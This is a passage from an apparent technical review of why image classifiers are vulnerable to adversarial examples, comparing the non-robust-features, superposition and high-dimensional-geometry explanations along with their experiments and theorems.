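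The linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues did not account for why the boundary runs so close to the data. In this example, the boundary has to be close because the two class averages are only 6 units apart, while an image is about 100 units long. Even the best boundary is only 3 units from each average.

In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked for features that were both useful and fragile in CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs, using the images' principal components as linear features. The least robust components were also the least useful, so no single component was both useful and fragile. But adding up many weak, fragile components, each with the sign that matched the label, produced a feature that was both.

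### Training on images with the wrong labels

To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set in which only the non-robust features matched the label. They first trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a target class and used PGD, with an L2 limit of 0.5, to alter the image so that the network would assign it to that class. They then relabelled the altered image as the target class. A picture of a dog, with changes nobody could see, might now be labelled "frog". Finally, they trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

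They chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, the target could be any class. In the fixed version, it was always the next class in the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". The fixed version is the harder test. The visible features of a dog predict the label "frog" throughout training, so a network that relied on them would call real dogs frogs and get almost everything wrong.

The experimenters repeated this on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's photographs into nine broad classes such as dogs and birds, with a budget of 3. The new networks had these accuracies on clean test images:

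| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the fixed version, only 16.2% of the network's answers on clean CIFAR-10 images matched the shifted labels, such as "frog" for a dog, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The network had therefore learned more from the invisible changes than from the visible objects.

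As a check, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the fixed CIFAR-10 set using an adversarially trained network. Small perturbations rarely change such a network's answer, so they should put little information about the target class into the image. A new network trained on this set gave the correct label for only 5.8% of clean images and the shifted label for 65.5%.

These results are hard to explain if adversarial perturbations exploit only leftover random weights. In that case, a new network would have learned a pattern that does not help classify clean images, and it would have failed the test.

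The account may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which Shamir and colleagues had left as the main open question for their model. Networks trained on different samples from the same distribution are likely to learn the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses those features should fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target set. The architectures that learned most from it were also the ones that, when trained normally, were fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This is the pattern the account predicts, though five architectures is a small sample.

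### Taking the fragile features out

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make ordinary training produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tried this using an adversarially trained network, treating the activations of its second-to-last layer as the features it uses. For each training image x, they started from a randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels until its activations nearly matched those of x. They then gave the adjusted image the label of x. Since the starting image had nothing to do with that label, any feature the robust network ignores should no longer predict it.

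They then trained a new network on these images without any attacks. For comparison, they built a second set in the same way from an ordinary network. The results on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by PGD, were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
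| Ordinary, on the robust network's features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on the ordinary network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The third row shows that the choice of images alone can make a network much more robust, so neither gradient descent nor the ResNet design always produces fragile networks. But the new network is much less robust than the adversarially trained one it came from. Part of the loss comes from differences between the artificial images and real ones. At a budget of 0.25, the network kept 62.5% accuracy on unseen images built by the same method, but about 48% on the normal test set.

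### How useful features tilt the boundary

Ilyas and colleagues also solve a simple case mathematically. The inputs of the two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the data vary in each direction. The best classifier takes the sign of

x · Σ⁻¹μ.

Because of the factor Σ⁻¹, it gives a large weight to any direction in which the classes differ slightly and the data vary very little.

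Suppose μ = (1, 0.1), with a variance of 1 in the first direction and 0.01 in the second. The weights are then 1 and 10. The boundary lies only 0.20 from each class mean, although the means are about 2 apart, and the accuracy is 92.1%. Tanay and Griffin described this kind of tilted boundary and explained strong tilting mainly by overfitting. Here, however, the tilt makes the classifier more accurate on new data, so better regularisation or more examples wouldn't remove it.

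Adversarial training against L2 perturbations changes the covariance that the classifier learns. In a slightly relaxed version of the problem, it learns the correct means but replaces Σ with

½Σ + (1/λ)·I + √( Σ/λ + ¼Σ² ),

where I is the identity matrix and 1/λ grows with the attacker's budget. With 1/λ = 0.1, the weights in the example become about 0.84 and 0.73. The boundary moves out to 0.82 from each mean, and accuracy falls to 86.1%, because the classifier now makes less use of a direction that really did help.

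### Features or bugs

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that two commentators, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but each reimplemented the relabelling experiment and got it to work. The dispute was therefore about what the result means.

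The new network might still have been learning from visible features. With random labels, a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs starts out uncorrelated with the label. But an attack towards "cat" may raise it by 0.1 and an attack towards "dog" may lower it by 0.1, and a network could learn from that small correlation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images, using only ten provably robust features. In the random version, the classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on clean images, so visible features may explain a good part of the 63.3% that Ilyas and colleagues found. In the fixed version it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so that version is the better evidence for non-robust features.

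Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labeled images even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, and had it label all the training images. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 images it got wrong, using its wrong labels. The new network classified 49.7% of test images correctly. In another experiment, he had a network trained on MNIST digits label pictures of clothes. A second network trained only on those pictures, with labels such as "8" for a dress, classified 91% of digits correctly.

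Wallace concludes that the relabelling experiment is a form of distillation, in which a new network recovers an old one from its answers, right or wrong. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree in *Discussion and Author Responses* that something like this happens, but say that the new network recovers the old one's features. A half-trained network may call a horse on grass a frog because of the green background, and the next network learns from this error that green suggests "frog", which is often true. If the old network's features had been useless on real images, the new network would have failed on those images too.

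The most serious objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He built adversarial examples that seem to carry no useful feature at all. An ordinary attack on a network f lowers the loss for the target class. His attack lowers the sum of two losses: that of f for the target class, and the average loss of ten other networks for the correct class. It therefore searches for changes that fool f but leave the other ten networks right. It fooled f about 99% of the time. He then tested how often the same images fooled a freshly trained network, and repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets:

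| Attack | Fools a new network | Accuracy after relabelling, correct labels | Accuracy after relabelling, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's attack, the new network learned nothing from the perturbations and labelled dogs as frogs. Each of these networks therefore has weaknesses that other networks don't share and from which we learn nothing about real images. Leftover random weights would produce this kind of weakness.

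He also constructed a problem in which the data contain no fragile pattern. The images are all black or all white (pixel values of about −1 or +1), with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand any L-infinity perturbation of up to 0.9 on these images. But when he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of them until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one epoch and became fragile only when it began to fit the wrong labels, which forced its output to change sharply between nearly identical images.

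In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues accept all of this. They say their claim was that many adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, so fixing the flaws in a network won't be enough. They also see support for their view in Nakkiran's results, because the perturbations from which the new network learned nothing were also the ones that didn't transfer.

I find the reply's main point convincing, but I think it overstates one detail. Engstrom and colleagues say that the new networks rely more on non-robust features than on visible ones, citing 43.7% for the correct labels against 16.2% for the shifted ones. Nakkiran's replication with ordinary L-infinity attacks found the reverse, with 23.7% for the correct labels and 40.4% for the shifted ones. Which kind of feature the networks rely on more seems to depend on the attack.

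The definition of a non-robust feature is also too loose. Goh points out that the sum of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one can count as useful and non-robust. For example, a feature could measure colour plus a large multiple of a corner pixel that is black in every training image. On normal images the sum equals the colour feature, so it predicts the label, but brightening the corner reverses the prediction. By the formal definition, the leftover weights of Melamed and colleagues could therefore be part of a "useful, non-robust feature". Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous for a similar reason. The relabelling experiment is stricter than the definition, because an attack on such a sum would change only the corner. The colour would still match the original class, so a network trained on the relabelled images would do badly on clean ones.

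By the end of the exchange, both sides agreed that the two kinds of adversarial example exist. It is still unclear how much each kind contributes to the attacks people use in practice. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) takes up this distinction and uses the term "adversarial bugs" only for examples that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights without adding or removing features of the data.

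### Whether other kinds of learning use these features

A pattern that helps a network predict labels may be of little use for anything else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with three methods that learn from images without labels. One learns to recognise two altered copies of the same picture as a pair, another fills in hidden patches, and the third removes added noise. Li and colleagues built robust and non-robust training sets as Ilyas and colleagues did, trained a network on each set with each method, and then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal features.

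Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with the original images, and used the lowest ratio across the three methods and ordinary supervised training as the score. For CIFAR-10, this score was 0.79 for the robust images and 0.31 for the non-robust ones. Adversarial examples built against a network trained with one method rarely fooled networks trained with another. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work only for one kind of learning, and not real features of the images.

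I think that conclusion goes too far. In the example with 10,000 pixel values, the class accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in any one value. A network that only has to fill in missing patches would gain almost nothing from learning the class pattern, yet that pattern predicts the label with 99.9% accuracy. A feature can therefore be real even if it helps only a learner that gets labels. The way Li and colleagues built the images may also have lowered the scores. The examples they show started from random noise, and when Ilyas and colleagues built non-robust images that way, even supervised training on them reached only 45.6% accuracy.

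The transfer result is harder to reconcile with the original account. If different networks share adversarial examples because the same fragile patterns are in the data, the training method should matter less than it does. The method evidently influences which of those patterns a network learns.

Li and colleagues also question the robustified images. Networks trained on these images without labels were hardly robust, and even the supervised network showed only limited robustness under AutoAttack with L-infinity perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues had tested theirs with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and one other attack, all in the L2 norm. The robustness they found may be real for that norm but seems narrower than their experiment suggested.

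### More features than dimensions

The activations of a layer with 20 neurons are a list of 20 numbers, or a point in a 20-dimensional space. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that each feature has its own direction in this space, and that the activations are a weighted sum of these directions:

h = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₖfₖ + b,

where fᵢ is the direction of feature i, aᵢ is its strength in the current input, and b is a constant.

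At most 20 directions in this space can all be perpendicular to each other. But most features are absent from most images (a picture of a dog rarely also contains a keyboard and a lighthouse), so a network can represent far more than 20 features if it lets their directions overlap a little. Researchers call this superposition. The overlap causes interference, so when feature i is active with strength aᵢ, feature j also seems to be active, with strength aᵢ·(fᵢ·fⱼ).

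*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that this interference is a major cause of adversarial examples, and perhaps the main one. It credits the idea to Elhage and colleagues, whose *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that an attacker can exploit interference in very small models.

If 100 directions of length 1 share a 20-dimensional space, their typical overlap (the root mean square of fᵢ·fⱼ) is at least 0.2, however the network arranges them. Suppose one feature, the target, overlaps by 0.2 or −0.2 with each of the other 99. On a normal input, where just one of the others is active, with strength 1, the target seems active with a strength of at most 0.2. The network can remove this false signal by subtracting 0.3 from the target's strength and setting any negative result to zero.

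An attacker can instead change each of the other 99 features by 0.1, upwards where the overlap is positive and downwards where it is negative. The target then appears with a strength of 99 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.98, or 1.68 after the subtraction, without being changed directly. If the signs were random, the total would typically be about 0.2, and the subtraction would still remove it. The linear explanation uses the same arithmetic, but for pixels instead of features inside the network. The effect can repeat at each layer, since the false features in one layer are inputs to the next.

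On this view, adversarial perturbations look like noise because they combine many features whose directions overlap with the target's but which are otherwise unrelated to it.

### Superposition in toy models

In a real network nobody knows the full list of features, so nobody can measure superposition exactly. Gorton and Lewis therefore began with toy models whose features they had chosen themselves. The input x is a list of 100 feature strengths. The model compresses it into 20 hidden units, h = Wx, and tries to rebuild it as

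x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b).

Training minimises the mean squared difference between x and x′. The measure of superposition is the sum of the squared entries of W divided by the number of hidden units. Since the vector for each learned feature has a length of about 1, this gives the number of features per dimension, and a value above 1 means superposition.

They controlled superposition through sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from an input. They trained 30 models at different sparsity levels, from every feature always being present to each appearing in 10% of inputs. Models trained on rarer features packed more of them into their 20 units. To attack the models, they added a little noise to an input and then took one gradient step to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. The step had an L2 size of 10% of the average input length.

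The models became more vulnerable as superposition increased. The correlation was about 0.99 with the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used. With the gradient attack, vulnerability dipped where the models stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip. One plausible reason is that each feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker has few overlaps to add up.

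They then tested the reverse by training new models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these models represented fewer features per dimension and were less vulnerable to attack. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the non-robust model as in the robust one. The robust models were often harder to attack than their level of superposition would suggest, so the pattern of the overlaps probably matters as well as their number.

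This is good evidence that the mechanism works, but it doesn't show how much the mechanism matters in real networks. A toy model only has to copy its input, and it has few ways to fail other than leaving features out or letting them interfere. It has no classes, no hidden patterns that predict a label, and only one hidden layer. A strong link between interference and vulnerability is roughly what we would expect from that design.

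### Superposition in ResNet-18

To study real networks, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet-18 models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, here eight times as many as the layer has dimensions, and is trained to reconstruct the layer's activations from a few of them at a time. Reconstruction should be harder when a layer packs more features together, so Gorton and Lewis treat a high reconstruction error as a sign of superposition.

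They allowed the autoencoders 8, 16 or 32 active directions per input. With the same number of directions, the error was consistently lower for the more robust networks. They write that they know of no way robustness could lower this error except by reducing superposition.

The work of Ilyas and colleagues suggests a different reading of the same change. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, the layer has fewer features left, and a dictionary of fixed size will describe them better. Superposition also falls, since the same number of dimensions holds fewer features. But the network would be more robust because the features it dropped were fragile, not because the remaining ones overlap less. The autoencoder's error would be lower under either explanation.

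Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary directions were active on clean and attacked images. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues raised it only to 128. In earlier stages, both attacks raised it by up to about 40%. An attack that works by activating many overlapping features should increase the count. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations might need more directions for any unfamiliar input, so a comparison with blurred or noisy images would help tell these explanations apart.

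The ResNet evidence also leaves open whether reducing superposition makes a network robust. The networks differed in how they were trained against attacks, and Gorton and Lewis observed that the estimated superposition differed too. This suggests that making a network robust reduces superposition, but adversarial training changes many things at once, so the lower superposition could be a side effect rather than a cause of the robustness. To test whether it is a cause, someone would have to change the superposition directly and then attack the network. Gorton and Lewis could do that in toy models by changing the sparsity, but they acknowledge that they had no method for doing it in a real network.

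### Telling the two accounts apart

Both accounts can explain the relabelling experiment. Ilyas and colleagues think the perturbation that makes a network classify a dog as a frog contains a faint pattern that real frogs also have, so a network that learns the pattern will recognise real frogs. Gorton and Lewis think the perturbation activates a mixture of useful features that happen to overlap with the frog features, and that a new network can learn from this mixture.

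Superposition needs an extra assumption here. The new network starts from its own random weights, so it can learn something useful only if its features end up overlapping in much the same way as the old network's. That may be true, because features that often occur together in images could push different networks towards similar arrangements. In the toy models, ordinary and adversarially trained versions did have very similar arrangements at the same sparsity. Nakkiran's attack would then exploit the overlaps peculiar to one network. But superposition can explain transfer by shared overlaps and failure to transfer by unshared ones, so neither result counts against it until someone measures the overlaps.

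A sharper test would be to train accurate networks that use the same features but arrange them differently. Attacks should stop transferring between these networks if superposition is the main cause, but should still transfer if the main cause is fragile patterns in the data.

Another test would be to widen a network's layers. If its features stayed the same, Gorton and Lewis would expect them to overlap less and the network to become more robust, whereas Ilyas and colleagues would expect little change. Kent found that extra channels made little consistent difference to how much an attack grows inside a network. This is only slight evidence against superposition, because a wider network may use the extra room to store more features.

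Some fragile networks don't fit either account well. Melamed and colleagues trained one such network on seven points along a line. The data contained no faint pattern that helped predict the label, and the network's 100 hidden neurons were more than enough for data that vary in a single direction. Nakkiran's black and white images are a similar case, unless memorising about a thousand wrong labels forces the network to squeeze in extra features.

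## The view that high-dimensional geometry puts errors close to every input

The explanations so far all attribute errors to some property of the network, such as leftover weights, steep layers or the features it has learned. The geometric explanation applies to any classifier. In a space with many dimensions, even a very small set of errors can lie close to nearly every input, so a network that is almost always right may still make an error that an attacker can trigger with a small change to the input. The mathematics is solid, but whether it applies to photographs is much less clear.

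### A small set that is close to everything

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the surface of a sphere of radius 1, in a round cap at the north pole. On an ordinary globe, a point on the equator is 1.37 from the edge of this cap, measured along the surface, which is most of the way to the pole.

On a sphere in 500 dimensions, a point is a list of 500 numbers whose squares add up to 1, so the average square is 1/500. A random point's height towards the pole is one of these numbers. This height is approximately normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√500, or about 0.045. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations about 1% of the time, so a cap covering 1% of the surface begins at a height of 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. Most points have heights near zero, so they are only about 0.10 from the cap, compared with a distance of about 1.41 between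 two random points.

Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. The cap is also the best case for the classifier, because the isoperimetric inequality implies that errors with the same total area but any other shape are at least as close to the other points on average.

Making the errors rarer moves them away only slowly:

| Share of the sphere that is wrong | Average distance to an error, 500 dimensions | The same, 150,528 dimensions |
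|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.012 |
| 1 in 10¹² | 0.31 | 0.018 |
| 1 in 10²⁰ | 0.41 | 0.024 |

Errors too rare for an ordinary test set to reveal can therefore still be close to most points.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this on an artificial problem in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. The network has to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions an input lies on. One sphere has radius 1 and the other 1.3. The points are spread evenly over each sphere, so the data manifold is known exactly. A perfect classifier exists, since it only has to measure the input's length.

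They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 50 million random points. It made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then attacked it with PGD, rescaling the point to its original length after every step so that it stayed on its sphere. Its correct label therefore stayed the same, and the training distribution could still produce it. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, even the closest two were 1.25 apart.

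Below 100 dimensions, the attack could no longer find errors once the network was well trained. At 100 dimensions, the errors were about 0.7 away.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that if a model is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. This is the cap calculation again, and it holds however the model works. To see how close real networks come to the limit, they trained 60 networks of three designs on between 1,000 and an unlimited number of examples. Whenever errors were common enough to count, the measured distance was close to the limit, even for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters.

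On this problem, the geometry explains why errors are close to inputs, leaving only the existence of errors to explain. Raising the average distance to the nearest error from 0.10 to 0.21 would require cutting the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million.

The most accurate network's errors were closer than the geometry requires, though. It made no errors on 10 million random points from the inner sphere, so its error rate there is very probably below 3 in 10 million. A single cap of that size would be 0.22 away from a point on the sphere, on average. The measured distance was 0.18, and a cap that close would cover about 3 points in 100,000, which would have produced nearly 300 errors in the test. The errors were presumably closer because they were scattered over many places.

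A simpler network shows how errors can be both rare and close. It squares its hidden values and adds them up, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid,

Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1,

where the zᵢ are the input's coordinates after a rotation. The network is perfect if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. With unlimited training data, it reached a perfect solution. With a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but well over half of its 500 coefficients were outside the range. (The paper gives the number as 325 in one place and 394 in another.) For a random point, each zᵢ² is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average coefficient and the wrong ones cancel out. An attacker can move the point towards a direction in which the coefficient is too large, where nothing cancels.

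Training can create such errors. Gilmer and colleagues started the same kind of network from a perfect solution and trained it further. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps the attack found errors again.

They were cautious about extending the theorem to real images, and their measurements on MNIST justify that caution. They cut across the direction in which digits vary most to construct a set that contains 1% of the digits but is 6.59 away from a digit on average. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, and its errors were only 1.3 away. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues made more errors, 1.4%, but they were about 5.0 away. Unlike a sphere, which is equally wide in every direction, digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so a classifier's errors can be far away if they lie at the end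 of a long direction. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows networks to be much more robust than ordinary ones at the same accuracy.

### A theorem for classifiers without errors

The argument from error rates doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors on the data. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, used the classifier's decision boundary instead. They treat images as points in a cube, with each of n pixel values between 0 and 1. Choose any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and draw a random image of that class. With probability at least

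1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

the classifier either gets the image wrong or assigns another label somewhere within an L2 distance of ε. Here U is the highest value of the class's probability density. (The published statement has 2π in the exponent, a misprint that *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* corrects.) The proof again uses concentration of measure. All the other labels together fill at least half of the cube, so nearly every point of the cube is close to one of them.

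If the images of a class were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1 and adversarial examples would be unavoidable. More than 99% of the images would be within a distance of 1 of a point with another label, which is small compared with the cube's diagonal of 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for 224×224-pixel photographs.

But U can be enormous. Suppose a class of CIFAR-10-sized images is spread evenly over a smaller box, in which each pixel value covers only 90% of its range. The box fills 0.9³⁰⁷² of the cube, so U is about e³²⁴, and the bound is below zero, and so guarantees nothing, until ε reaches about 10. If each value covers half of its range, ε has to reach about 26, nearly half the cube's diagonal. The bound is also weak for L-infinity attacks. At ε = 8/255, this form of the bound guarantees nothing even for images spread evenly over the whole cube.

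Shafahi and colleagues don't claim that real images meet the condition. They describe a class of images for which robustness has no fundamental link to dimension, and argue that the data distribution is the main cause of vulnerability.

### Images that fill very little of the space

In high dimensions, most of the volume of any solid shape is close to its surface. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that natural images may still all lie near the centre of their region, far from any boundary, in which case the geometric argument fails.

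Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, made this objection precise. They call a class concentrated if nearly all of its images lie in a set of tiny volume. "Localised" is a better word, because "concentrated" is easy to confuse with concentration of measure, which has almost the opposite implication. Formally, a class is localised if some set S contains at least a share 1 − δ of its images and has a volume of at most C·e^(−nε), where C is a constant.

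Their first theorem applies to images scaled to a length of at most 1. If some classifier has a robust error of at most δ at an L2 budget of ε, then at least one class must be localised, meaning that most of its images fit into a tiny fraction of the volume. If most of the class's images are safe from attack, those images lie deeper than ε inside the region with their label, and in high dimensions hardly any volume is that deep. For example, shrinking a ball of radius 1 by 0.01 in 3,072 dimensions leaves 0.99³⁰⁷² of its volume, or about 4 parts in 10¹⁴.

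Localisation alone doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes might occupy the same small set. The paper's second theorem therefore assumes that each class k has its own set Sₖ, which contains all but a share δ of the class's images. It also assumes that at most a share γ of those images lie within 2ε of another class's set. Under these conditions, some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. It assigns label k to everything within ε of Sₖ, after removing any overlaps.

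One of their examples places one class in a cap of radius 0.1 around a point P on a high-dimensional sphere. The density rises so steeply towards P that the distance from P is evenly distributed between 0 and 0.1. The other class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. Since the density at P is infinite, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no guarantee for the small class. A flat cut along the edge of the cap separates the two classes. An attacker who can move an input by at most 0.01 can change the label of only the outermost 10% of the small class and almost none of the other class, however many dimensions the sphere has.

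The two theorems are compatible. If images are spread out, adversarial examples are inevitable, and if they are localised and well separated, a robust classifier exists. Pal and colleagues don't show that training would produce such a classifier.

Which case real images belong to has to be measured. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey, describes several attempts to estimate how robust a classifier could be on a given data set. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested directly whether image classes are localised. For each class, it measured the volume of the smallest box around the images, with sides along the principal components, and wrote the volume as e^(−λn). For 15 kinds of vegetable seed, λ averaged 0.80 at 32×32 pixels and 2.91 at 96×96. Food photographs and computer-generated pictures gave similar results.

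With these volumes, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues can be positive only if the attacker's mean squared change per pixel exceeds about λ/π. For λ = 0.80 that is 0.25, equivalent to moving every pixel by half its range, which is enough to turn any image uniform grey. Most of the successful attacks in the same experiments needed mean squared changes below 0.0001.

The boxes are probably too small, because the experimenters had only 300 original photographs of each kind of seed and produced the rest by cropping, rotating and otherwise altering them. But the theorem would cover an attack of 0.0001 only if λ were about 2,500 times smaller, and correcting the boxes could not reduce it that much. The classes therefore meet the first condition for robustness, but it is unknown whether they are also far enough apart.

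The same paper reports attacks on 192 networks at four image sizes. If distance to the boundary followed the cube theorem with a fixed U, it would not depend on image size. The measured distances did change with size, but not in a consistent direction. For the most robust network at each size, the L2 distance at 400 pixels a side was about 2.6 times the distance at 64 on food photographs, and about 1.3 times on the generated pictures. But for an ordinary ResNet-50 identifying which of ten programs generated a picture, the L2 distance fell from about 0.29 to 0.16.

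It also extends the theorem to attackers who want a particular wrong label. In the cube, the distance to any class that covers at least a thousandth of the volume is at most about 1.5 more than the theorem's upper bound on the distance to the nearest boundary. This result also assumes that images are spread out. In the experiments, forcing a chosen label took 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change needed to cause any wrong label, averaged over the target classes.

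### Networks with random weights

Other theorems make assumptions about the weights instead of the images. In *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, Daniely considers one fixed input x and a network with random weights. The weights in the first layer have no preferred direction, so drawing a new set of them is statistically the same as rotating the input. Suppose also that flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output, as it does for some activation functions. Half of all the rotated inputs then get each label, and by concentration of measure nearly all of them lie close to the other half. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), the label changes within a distance of

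(τ / √(d − 2)) · ‖x‖,

where d is the number of values at each position of the input. In a fully connected network, the whole image counts as one position. For d = 150,528 and 95% certainty, the distance is about 2.8% of the image's length. A convolutional network that reads a colour photograph pixel by pixel has only three values at each position, and the bound is then longer than the image itself.

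*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) replaces d with the total number of input values N. It proves that a single gradient step with a length of order ‖x‖/√N changes the label with probability at least 95%. In the proof, the output of a random network is at most some constant a, its slope at x is at least C, and the slope changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Following the gradient for that distance therefore changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to flip its sign.

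The theorem applies only to networks with a fixed depth, smooth activation functions (which excludes the standard ReLU, max(0, x)) and layers that don't widen much from one to the next. The number of channels must also exceed some multiple of the logarithm of the number of positions. That logarithm is about 11 for a 224×224-pixel photograph, so three colour channels are probably too few.

These theorems show that a convolutional design does not by itself make a network robust, at least for the networks they cover. They imply much less about trained networks, because training selects weights that would be extremely unlikely in a random draw. Training can remove the fragility, as it did in the quadratic network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on unlimited data, or make it worse. In Kent's measurements, a two-layer convolutional network with random weights slightly shrank adversarial changes,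 but after training it enlarged them more than 500-fold. A proof about trained networks has to follow how the weights change during training, as Melamed and colleagues did for two-layer networks.

### The size of the set a network recognises

Salvatore and colleagues apply the geometric argument to the network's classes instead of the data. They define the perceptual manifold of a class as the set of all inputs for which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. They argue that if this set extends in nearly every direction, any image will be close to it.

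Sampling the set starts with uniform noise (every pixel value is a random number between 0 and 1). Gradient ascent then raises the probability of the class until it passes 90%.

They measure the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λⱼ of the samples along their principal components:

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

If the variance is spread equally over k directions and is zero in all others, the ratio is k. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate is based on each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by its distance to the nearest. In a set of dimension d, the share of samples with a quotient below μ is 1 − μ^(−d), so the median quotient is about 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.035 in 20. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with d, so Salvatore and colleagues treat the high values as lower bounds.

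| Network and image size | Pixel values | Participation ratio: network's class / photographs | Nearest-neighbour estimate: network's class / photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 / about 10 | at least 500 / about 20 |
| CLIP, 32×32 | 3,072 | about 2,650 / 10 to 11 | at least 412 / 21 to 23 |
| CLIP, 224×224 | 150,528 | over 135,000 / about 20 | at least 3,450 / about 45 |
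| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 / about 20 | not measured |

CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Using a string of meaningless letters as the caption gave about the same dimensions as using "a photo of a bedroom". The samples from CLIP and from the ordinary networks look like static.

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues calculate how far a random point of the cube is from a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre. In D dimensions, the expected squared distance is approximately

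(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid is flat. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when squared, and each flat direction adds that much. The second term is the distance that remains in the other directions.

For D = 3,072, an ellipsoid with few dimensions is at a squared distance of about 500, while a full-dimensional one in their simulation is at about 50. (The formula gives only 11 for the radii they used, because it treats an uneven ellipsoid as a ball.) A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but Shamir and colleagues needed to move CIFAR-10 images by only about 0.3 to change their labels. High dimension alone therefore doesn't explain most of the closeness.

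### What the starting noise adds

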